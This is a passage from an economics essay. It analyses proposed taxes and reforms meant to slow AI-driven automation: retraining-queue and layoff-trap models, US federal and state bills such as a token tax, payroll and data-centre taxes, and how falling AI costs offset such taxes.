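According to Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show that even good automation can come too fast when displaced workers are slow to find new jobs and cannot borrow in the meantime. Suppose automation costs a worker $20,000 this year but brings her $23,000 in three years, once she has a better job. At 4% interest, the later gain is worth about $20,400 today, so the change seems worthwhile. If she can borrow only at 20%, the gain is worth about $13,300 to her. She would rather have kept her job for longer, but the firm ignores this difference in value.

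This argument supports slowing automation while people are short of money, but not reducing it permanently. Cheap loans or better unemployment benefits would address the shortage more directly, without delaying the gains from automation. A tax makes more sense if the government cannot get money to displaced workers quickly.

Levy Yeyati studies a different bottleneck, the limited number of places in retraining. In the model, the number of people who complete retraining each year is:

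***M* = *Z* × (1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))**

*U* is the number of displaced workers waiting or retraining, *Z* is the most people the system can handle in a year, and *ρ* is the rate at which people finish when there is no queue. Suppose *Z* is 100,000 and *ρ* is 0.5. If 50,000 people are in the system, about 22,000 finish each year, or 44%. With 400,000 people, about 86,000 finish, or only 22%. One more displaced worker then adds just 0.07 completions a year, so most of her chance of finishing comes from lowering the chances of others in the queue. An employer has no reason to take this harm to other workers into account.

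Levy Yeyati compares two paths that end with the same amount of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast one. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently is 8% on the slow path and 26% on the fast one. To make up for this, AI would have to raise labour productivity by at least 7.2%, counting the value of free time to people who stop working, or by 12% counting only market output. If the productivity gain is large enough, getting it ten years sooner is therefore worth the damage.

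Displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs other workers in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years if the displacement happens five years later. Because the job will disappear eventually on either path, the relevant cost is the difference of 0.83 years, or about $50,000 if average earnings are $60,000. An ideal tax on replacing workers would be highest when the queue is longest, so that some firms would wait.

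More training places would shorten the queue without delaying adoption, although governments cannot add instructors quickly. As retraining capacity shrinks, the productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption rises from 3.4% to 9.0%. It then falls to 7.6%, because in a very poor system many people give up even when adoption is slow. A government that set the tax by this model would need to know how well its retraining system works, which few governments do.

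### When firms lose each other's customers

A common fear about AI is that firms will lay off so many people that nobody can afford their products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this scenario with firms that foresee the danger but still cannot avoid it.

Suppose five competing firms each employ 100 workers at $50,000 a year. AI can do a worker's job for $20,000, a saving of $30,000. Workers spend half their income on the five firms' products, and a displaced worker recovers 20% of the lost income elsewhere. Each replacement therefore costs the five firms a combined $20,000 in sales, but the firm that automates loses only $4,000 of that. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the yearly cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from nothing for the first job a firm automates to $40,000 for the last.

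Each firm keeps replacing people until the $30,000 saving no longer covers the fitting cost and its own $4,000 of lost sales, which happens at 65 jobs. If the five firms decided together, they would count the full $20,000 of lost sales and each would stop at 25 jobs.

| What the firms do | Jobs replaced per firm | Change in a firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody automates | 0 | – |
| All five decide together | 25 | +$125,000 |
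| Each decides alone | 65 | −$195,000 |
| One firm holds out while the others replace 65 | 0 at that firm | −$1,040,000 at that firm |

All five would be better off if nobody had automated, but a firm that holds out alone does far worse. An agreement would not last either, because each member would gain by breaking it. The remedy in the model is a tax equal to the damage that a firm does to its rivals:

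**tax per replaced job = *ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*)**

Here *ℓ* is the total loss of sales and *N* is the number of firms. In the example, the tax is $16,000 a year and reduces the number of people each firm replaces from 65 to 25. A tax on profits would leave the number at 65, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still earns the most by replacing that many. A universal basic income would not change the number either, because it would raise sales by the same amount whatever an individual firm did. Retraining helps, since people who find good jobs keep spending. If they ended up with higher pay than before, firms would automate too little, and the tax should become a subsidy.

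The example so far assumes that the owners spend none of their profits on the five firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also examine what happens when owners do buy them. If owners spend half their profits on these products, as workers do with their wages, their formula gives 58 replaced jobs per firm instead of 65. The best joint choice is still 25, so the firms still automate too much, though by slightly less.

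However, the formula still treats the money that firms pay for AI and for fitting it into the work as if it disappeared. The $50,000 that used to go to the worker now goes to the AI supplier, the people who install the system and the owners. If they spend half of it on the five firms' products, sales rise by $25,000, which more than replaces the $20,000 lost, so the firms have no reason to regret automating.

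Investing the profits also supports demand, because a company that builds a data centre pays builders and electricians, who buy things too. Total demand falls only if the money reaches people who save more of it and nobody else borrows those savings to spend or invest. A central bank would normally respond by cutting interest rates, but the model does not include them. The argument is more convincing for a deep recession, when rate cuts may not be enough, or for a town whose shops lose customers while the profits go elsewhere. But shops elsewhere gain customers, so a tax based only on the town's losses would be too high.

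In the basic model, firms also produce the same quantity however many people they replace. Lost demand only lowers the price, so customers as a group still get just as many goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that when they let AI raise output, their measure of welfare understates what people can buy.

They reply that looking at a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. The lost wages do have this effect, but whoever receives that money instead also spends in other industries. They say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs in industries with many competitors would support their argument, but accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test it.

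### How much these taxes would change a firm's choice

The recommended taxes differ greatly in size. In the break-even example, a worker costs $38,770 a year and a machine that replaces her is worth buying for up to $168,600. The table shows how much each tax would lower that maximum price, excluding any tax on the machine. The last row uses one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's sets of illustrative numbers, which gives a yearly tax of 35% of the replaced worker's wage in a market with many firms.

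| Tax on automation | Break-even price of the machine |
|---|---|
| None | $168,600 |
| Costinot and Werning: 1% to 6.42% | $158,400 to $166,900 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, first decade: 7% to 8.5% | $155,400 to $157,600 |
| Brookings paper, tasks where people have an advantage: 10.15% | $153,100 |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas: 35% of the wage | $114,800 |

If wages did not change, abolishing the employer's payroll tax would lower the limit to $156,800, about the same reduction as the robot tax in the third row would produce. So a government could have roughly the same effect on this decision by removing an existing bias as by creating a new one. But the payroll tax cut would cost the government about $2,700 a year for every such worker, including those not at risk of being replaced by a machine, while the robot tax would raise money.

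Only the demand argument supports a tax that would stop much automation, and it depends on the least secure assumption, that the money firms save on wages does not return to the economy as spending.

### Taxing consumption before AI

If AI reduces the demand for human work, governments will also need something else to tax. About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. They recommend moving toward taxes on consumption, and leaving AI equipment alone for now. (Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company, which had no say in the article.)

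Korinek and Lockwood follow the logic of Diamond and Mirrlees. A tax on a chatbot that someone uses at home is a tax on consumption, like a sales tax on a film. A tax on the same chatbot in an engineering firm raises the cost of everything the firm designs, and the firm's customers may then pay tax on top of that tax. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept a token tax or a tax on robot deliveries if only final customers pay it. They oppose taxes on owning robots or computing power, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

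They would also tax economic rents, meaning income above what is needed to make an activity worthwhile. Examples include the value of land, monopoly profits and income from data that nobody else can copy. In principle, such a tax does not discourage investment, because the activity is still worthwhile after tax. In practice, it is hard to tell a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

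Replacing a payroll tax with a consumption tax would make the choice between workers and machines more neutral, but by less than it seems. Higher prices reduce what a wage can buy, so workers may ask for higher pay, which would shrink the employer's saving. A consumption tax also takes a larger share of income from poor people, who save less of it. Korinek and Lockwood answer that governments can tax each person's yearly spending at progressive rates, or use the revenue to help people on low incomes. Neither measure would slow the loss of jobs, so their plan does not address the arguments about retraining queues or workers who cannot borrow.

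Their advice would change if AI systems ran companies themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned. Such systems would pay few wages and report little profit, and people would consume little of their output. Governments might then have to tax the resources the systems accumulate. The best rate would depend on how willing people are to postpone consumption, presumably because reinvested output benefits them only later, if at all.

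Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, would also leave the technology untaxed, but they would tax the workers who gain from it. In their model, the pay of engineers who can build AI grows faster than the economy, while the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls. A tax on the engineers can compensate these workers. If the aim is only to protect the replaced workers' old standard of living, the tax rate should rise at first and later fall, because the engineers become so rich that a small share of their pay is enough. If everyone is to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

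This works because the model lets the government tax each group separately and assumes that people work just as much whatever the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues drop both assumptions, which is largely why their analysis supports a robot tax. Jackson and Kanik also consider an AI industry with a single seller. That seller charges more than competing firms would, which slows adoption much as a tax would, except that the seller keeps the money. Adding an automation tax to that price could easily slow adoption too much.

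### A tax that follows wages

Most of these proposals assume that AI mainly replaces workers. Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, point out that even the heads of the leading American AI companies disagree about this. In their model, a fixed tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI makes workers more valuable instead, and a fixed subsidy designed for AI that makes workers more valuable does badly if AI replaces them.

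One proposed rule would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when they rise. Of the policies compared, it was the only one that left people better off in both cases. Supporters and opponents of faster AI could therefore both accept it before they know who is right.

Under the reform, the government would first remove the difference between the taxes on capital and labour, then introduce a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would adjust the sales tax rate, which could be negative, according to the unemployment or the change in real wages that AI had caused.

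It is hard to work out how much of a fall in real wages AI has caused. Suppose the rule adds two percentage points of tax for every 1% fall in real wages. If oil prices jump and real wages fall by 3%, AI users would face an extra six percentage points of tax for something unrelated to AI. The independent body would have to separate AI's effect from other causes. Economists still argue about how many jobs California's fast-food minimum wage eliminated, even though they can compare California with other states. A national effect of AI has no such comparison group.

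Average wages can also rise while pay falls for the workers the tax is meant to help. If AI raised engineers' pay by 10% and cut clerks' pay by 5%, the average could rise, and the rule would subsidise AI despite the clerks' losses. Basing the rate on wages in the most exposed occupations would avoid this, but the body would have to decide which occupations those are.

Wage figures arrive months late, and firms that expect a higher tax rate next year have a reason to automate now. The risk of firms automating early is greater with bespoke systems, which they pay for mostly at the start, than with subscriptions, which would be subject to the new rate as soon as it took effect.

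## Proposed taxes and reforms, and how far they could change the pace

By late 2026, American lawmakers had proposed taxes on replaced workers, AI use, data centres and AI companies, but Congress had passed none of them. Only four of the 34 options in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) apply to employers that automate. Most of the others would raise money from AI companies or make data centres pay for the costs they impose on nearby communities. Those taxes would slow automation only if they made AI noticeably more expensive to use.

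### Charging employers for replaced workers

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants firms to pay the equivalent of payroll tax when a machine takes over a person's work. He would define a unit of labour and tax it the same way whether a person or a machine supplies it, according to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026). If the firm in the break-even example owed the employer's 7.65% on the wage the machine replaced, it would pay about $2,700 a year, and the break-even price would fall from $168,600 to $156,800. If the firm also owed the worker's 7.65%, the price would fall to about $145,100.

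This is simple when one machine replaces one worker, but a unit of labour is hard to define for AI. Suppose a translator does 2,000 words a day for $200, and an AI system translates 2 million words for $20. Measured by the work done, the system has supplied 1,000 days of labour worth $200,000, and the 7.65% tax comes to $15,300. A tax that high would stop a great deal of translation that nobody would have paid a person to do. The labour law blog OnLabor instead treats the price of AI use as the "wage paid for machine labor", which makes the tax a sales tax on AI and reduces it to $1.53.

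Some state legislators have tried to tax dismissals directly. The New York State Assembly's *Robot tax act* (2025) would charge a corporation that replaced an employee with technology a surcharge equal to all the state and local taxes on that employee's last year of wages. If those taxes came to 5% of pay, the firm would pay a one-time $1,768 to replace the worker on $35,360, about 1% of the break-even price. The bill defines technology to include any computer application, which could cover a spreadsheet.

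The New York State Assembly's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025) would charge a corporation 2% of its taxable business income once enough employees had lost their jobs or much of their hours to automation. For a firm with 251 to 500 employees, the threshold is 50 people. A firm with 400 employees and $20 million of taxable income would pay nothing for displacing 49 of them and $400,000 for displacing either 50 or 150. A firm with no taxable income would pay nothing. The bill also has a 2% surcharge for using AI to search databases for patterns, which could apply to a shop that studies which products sell together, even if nobody there loses a job.

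Mississippi's bill would have charged up to $10,000 for each position lost to AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. That would lower the break-even price by $10,000 if the firm paid once, or by about $43,500 if it paid every year. Under the Mississippi Legislature's text, employers could reduce the tax by paying for retraining or creating new kinds of jobs. If they left a job unfilled because of AI after someone retired or resigned, they would owe half the normal rate on it for the first two years.

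That last rule fills a gap, since the Norwegian firms that faced higher payroll taxes shrank mainly by hiring less. But officials applying it have to decide why a firm left a vacancy open. A manager can blame a reorganisation or weak sales, and may be partly right. A firm can also dismiss its bookkeepers and buy the service from another company that uses AI. A new company that never hired bookkeepers would owe nothing, which would give it an advantage over established employers.

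None of these state bills has got far. The Mississippi bill failed in February 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Mississippi 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026), and New York's robot tax was in committee in January (BillTrack50's *NY A03719* (2025)). A New Jersey bill would instead give a tax credit of up to $750,000 to employers that adopt AI without cutting headcount. Headcount is much easier to check than the reason for a dismissal. But for a company with 10,000 employees, the maximum credit is $75 per worker, and many recipients would have kept their staff anyway.

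Gates first suggested a robot tax in 2017, and economists objected then that it would hold back useful machines. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Robert Seamans, who argued that taxing robots would reduce hiring and wage growth where they complement workers. Seamans later worked on the study of minimum wages and robots. Gates replies that critics overlook the wider value of work, and that with so much innovation "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency". He would also exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper. That aim is sensible, but tax officials would have to judge which uses help people and which replace them, even though some systems, such as a hospital's AI, may do both.

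### Taxing AI by use

The main proposal for a token tax is the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House on 6 August 2026. It went to two committees, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless someone reintroduces it. The bill aims to weaken the incentive to automate and to pay for jobs in areas such as child care and house building.

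Under the bill summarised in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, large AI companies would owe the higher of 2% of the market value of the tokens their models process and 3% of what they charge for AI services, including some dealings with related companies. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, on a measure that includes people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none.

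The bill includes the second calculation because a company could change what it counts as a token. Casar says in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* that taxing the higher amount keeps companies from avoiding tax this way. In practice, the bill should work mostly as a 3% tax on AI sales, with the token calculation as a safeguard. A company with $100 million of AI sales owes $3 million, so the token calculation matters only if its tokens are worth more than $150 million. That could happen if the company gave away a lot of AI use, sold it cheaply as part of other software or ran its models for its own purposes.

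Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company running such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This again raises the problem of identifying replaced workers. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no AI supplier whose records the tax office could check.

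Customers might also switch to foreign providers. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists this among the objections to taxing AI at the provider. At a 3% tax rate, few firms would take the trouble to test a new model and move their data, but more might if the rate rose to 20% in a deep recession. Taxing customers' use of AI, wherever the provider is, would remove most of the advantage of switching. European countries already charge value-added tax on many digital services from abroad. Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor in Geneva, argues in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that an AI tax needs a global approach.

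The tax would raise little at its starting rates. If taxable sales were $200 billion a year, a 3% tax would bring in $6 billion. A job with the health cover and paid leave that the bill requires might cost $75,000 a year, so that would fund about 80,000 jobs. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, answers that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong, and more if they are right. That holds only if AI sales and job losses grow together. If AI mostly makes workers more productive, sales could boom while few people need the jobs the tax funds.

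Unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the unemployment trigger can bring in the tax for reasons unrelated to AI, making AI more expensive just when firms are short of money. The trigger could also miss people who move to worse jobs or retire early. Senator Brian Schatz's office has planned a similar trigger. One of his two draft bills would start a government response when unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, and the other would tax AI companies' revenue, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026).

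Many economists would rather tax profits, so that firms can first use AI wherever it is most productive. Casar replies that a company's profits may have little to do with AI, whereas revenue from a token tax would grow with AI use. Taxing sales would also reach OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Ramzanali notes are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. But a tax on sales applies equally to software that replaces a clerk and software that helps a nurse. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* makes the same objection to taxing computing power. The bill exempts some research and non-profit uses. At 3%, the tax is too low to do much harm to helpful uses or to save many jobs.

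### Taxing machines and data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders' proposals cover both factory machines and software. His staff's report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), describes automation as technology that performs repetitive or mechanical tasks. According to the Tax Foundation, which opposes the idea, Sanders would no longer let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year and would add excise taxes on automating technology.

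Ending full expensing would not require a new definition of a robot. On Chodorow-Reich's estimate, it would raise the yearly cost of equipment by about 2.5%, lowering the break-even price from $168,600 to about $164,500. But it would apply equally to equipment that needs workers, such as a bakery's new oven, and the American factories that gained most from faster deductions hired more people. An excise tax could exempt such equipment, but someone would have to decide which machines qualify. Repetitive work would be a poor test, because almost every machine does it, including a restaurant dishwasher.

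Other senators would single out data centres. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a white paper that Senator Ron Wyden published in August 2026. His proposal would deny data centres full expensing and some other tax breaks, and would tax their operators' gross receipts. Wyden's priority for the money is helping people harmed by AI. He asked for comments by the end of August and planned a fuller draft for the autumn.

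Senator Mark Warner had already introduced a bill in July to end full expensing for AI data centres. According to the Tax Foundation, the bill defines these as sites that use at least 20% of their capacity to develop or run AI, but lets them keep the deduction if they meet a high environmental standard. An operator could stay below 20% by spreading its AI work across several buildings, and meeting the environmental standard would not reduce the number of clerical jobs that AI replaces.

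Representative Andrea Salinas would charge larger data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year. Electricity is easy to measure, so this is the hardest of these taxes to avoid without leaving the country. Suppose a data centre pays eight cents per kilowatt-hour, and electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of an AI service. The tax would then raise the cost of the service by about 1.25%. It would also apply to electricity that larger data centres use for video streaming and hospital records.

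The main weakness of all the data centre taxes is that data centres could move abroad, and American firms could still use the AI that runs there. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation thinks Wyden's and Warner's proposals could drive investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about losing data centres, but he would start by abolishing their subsidies, because he expects companies to build them anyway. If he is right, ending the subsidies would save public money without slowing AI much.

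Sanders has also proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The tax would change who receives the profits from automation without directly raising the price of AI. It could still slow development if investors feared another.

These proposals all come from Democrats or from Sanders, an independent. Rohit Kumar of the accountancy firm PwC told Leddy that he wasn't hearing of any AI tax proposals from Republicans and expected them to be wary of the subject after a social media post by President Trump on 31 August. A new federal tax on AI therefore seems unlikely while Republicans can block it.

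### Taxing labour less

A payroll tax cut avoids most of these problems. The government already knows what each employer pays in wages, so it doesn't have to define a robot, and where the AI runs doesn't matter. A cut also doesn't penalise machines that help workers. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) argues that levelling the taxes on labour and machines is necessary to preserve jobs.

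Cutting the employer's rate would be expensive for its effect. A cut of one percentage point would save $354 a year on the worker in the break-even example. If the employer kept all of that saving, the break-even price would fall by about $1,500, less than 1%. American wages and salaries exceed $10 trillion a year, so the cut would cost the government roughly $100 billion a year. To replace that money with a 3% tax on AI sales, the government would need more than $3 trillion of taxable sales a year.

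A large payroll tax cut therefore needs a broader source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxes toward consumption. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* prefers stronger taxes on income from capital, where it expects much of AI's gains to go. One option is to tax the rise in value of shares that wealthy investors never sell, which is currently untaxed, as ITEP, a tax research institute, points out. None of these taxes requires defining automation. They could fund a payroll tax cut, but some of that cut would probably go to higher wages, which would help workers while leaving machines nearly as attractive to firms as before.

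A government could make the cut more cost-effective by limiting it to jobs close to the break-even point, such as junior office work. But it would then have to choose which occupations qualify, and employers would relabel jobs to get the cut. Sweden avoided this by basing its cut on age, which employers cannot easily misreport, though many young people hold jobs that are not close to being automated.

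### Comparing the measured effects

Three of the best measurements of how policy affects automation cover different policies, outcomes and countries. A 10% rise in American minimum wages increased robot adoption by 8%. Norway's payroll tax rise increased the share of firms importing automation equipment by two percentage points, from a base of 23%. In South Korea, robot installations fell by about 30% relative to Japan after the government cut its tax credit by two points.

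To put them on one scale, we have to assume how much each policy changed the cost of a worker relative to a machine. The second column of the table contains those assumptions:

| Policy | Change in relative cost | Change in the measure of automation per 1% |
|---|---|---|
| American minimum wages, if factory labour costs rose by 1% | 1% | 8% |
| American minimum wages, if factory labour costs rose by 5% | 5% | 1.6% |
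| Norway's payroll tax, if wages did not fall | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| South Korea's tax credit, if nothing else changed | 2% | 15% |

Minimum wages appear to have either five times the effect of Norway's payroll tax or the same effect, depending on a number that nobody measured. The Korean figure is based on the assumption that the credit caused the entire fall, although the government changed other taxes at the same time. Even if that assumption is right, the figure's uncertainty range runs from about 1.5% to 25%.

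Even with the right costs, the figures in the last column would not be directly comparable. The American study counted firms that imported a robot for the first time, the Norwegian study counted firms that imported any automation equipment in a given year, and the Korean figure is for robots, not firms. The policies also lasted for different lengths of time and affected different workers.

The choice of scale greatly affects predictions. For a 3% tax on AI, we would expect about 5% less adoption using the Norwegian figure and 45% less using the Korean one. Neither prediction is very reliable, because all three studies concern machines that firms buy, whose prices change far more slowly than the price of AI.

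### How quickly falling costs offset a tax

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is nearly 5% a week. A 10% tax raises a price of $1.00 to $1.10, so the price before tax has to fall to about 91 cents for the customer to pay $1.00 again. In general:

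**years until the price fall offsets the tax = ln(1 + tax rate) / ln(yearly fall in cost)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the yearly fall is 13 on Epoch AI's estimate. For a 10% tax, the result is 0.037 years, or about two weeks. The table compares this with slower price falls:

| Tax on AI use | Cost falls 13-fold a year | Cost halves each year | Cost falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
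| 3% | 4 days | 16 days | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 months |
| 100% | 14 weeks | 1 year | 3 years |

A 10% tax keeps AI 10% more expensive than it would otherwise be, so firms reach every later price about two weeks late. If price is what holds adoption back, the tax delays adoption by only about two weeks. A one-year delay would require a 1,200% tax if prices fell at Epoch AI's rate. If the government raised the tax by ten percentage points because unemployment had gone up, falling costs would offset the increase before the next monthly figures came out.

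This assumes that the tax is a percentage of the price, as in Casar's bill. A fixed charge per token would become a higher percentage as prices fell. A charge of $1 on a service that costs $10 is a 10% tax, but a year later the same service would cost 77 cents and the tax would be 130%. A fixed charge could therefore slow adoption much more, though it would soon be prohibitive for cheap uses unless Congress kept lowering it.

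The price of AI may also fall more slowly than Epoch AI estimates if suppliers raise their margins or run short of chips and electricity. The 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of performance, but many firms keep moving to newer models that cost more and use more tokens per task, so their AI bills may not fall at all. These firms are getting better results, however, and the tax would have to outweigh that improvement to change their decisions.

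In many offices, integration and staff costs matter more than the price of the AI. In the earlier example of an AI system that does an hour's work for $1, a 10% tax lowers the longest worthwhile checking time from 58.8 minutes to 58.7. Neither the tax nor a further fall in price would have much effect on a firm whose main problem is checking the work. But much of the price of a bespoke system is programmers' time, which does not get 13 times cheaper each year. If the tax covered that part too, falling AI costs would take much longer to offset it.

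A tax on robots would also have a longer effect. If robot prices fell by 5% a year, the decline would take nearly two years to offset a 10% tax. So the same tax rate could slow automation noticeably in a warehouse but hardly at all in an office.

### Loosening labour regulation

Governments could also make workers cheaper to employ by lowering the minimum wage or relaxing rules on dismissal and safety. This would require no new tax, but workers would bear most of the burden.

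Suppose the government cuts a legal minimum wage of $17 an hour by 10%. If wages fall by the full amount, the break-even price drops from $168,600 to about $151,700, and firms keep workers they would otherwise have replaced with machines priced between those two figures. If that saves two jobs in every hundred, the hundred workers together give up about $354,000 a year in pay, or $177,000 per job saved. Employers and customers gain that money, so it isn't a loss to the whole economy, and lower pay may lead some firms to hire more people. But it is an expensive way for low-paid workers to protect each other's jobs. Where employers have the power to set wages, the cut could encourage automation, because a moderate minimum wage can make it cheaper to hire one more person.

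If the price of AI is holding back adoption, cheaper labour, like a tax, would delay automation only briefly. At Epoch AI's rate, falling AI costs would offset a 10% pay cut in about 15 days, but the workers' pay would stay lower.

Weaker dismissal rules make employers more willing to hire, but they could also speed up the replacement of current staff, especially by AI. A government that wanted to slow this replacement could weaken the rules for new hires only, but young workers would then have less security than older colleagues in the same job.

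Weaker safety rules would make dangerous work cheaper for employers, but partly by shifting costs to the people who get hurt. Argentina's reform suggests that governments can sometimes lower the cost of disputes without causing more accidents, though it added a step before injured workers could go to court.

Simpler paperwork would take the least from workers. If combining a government's payroll filings into one form saved a small firm $200 per employee a year, the break-even price would fall by about $870. That is roughly half what the firm would pay under New York's robot tax for replacing the same worker.
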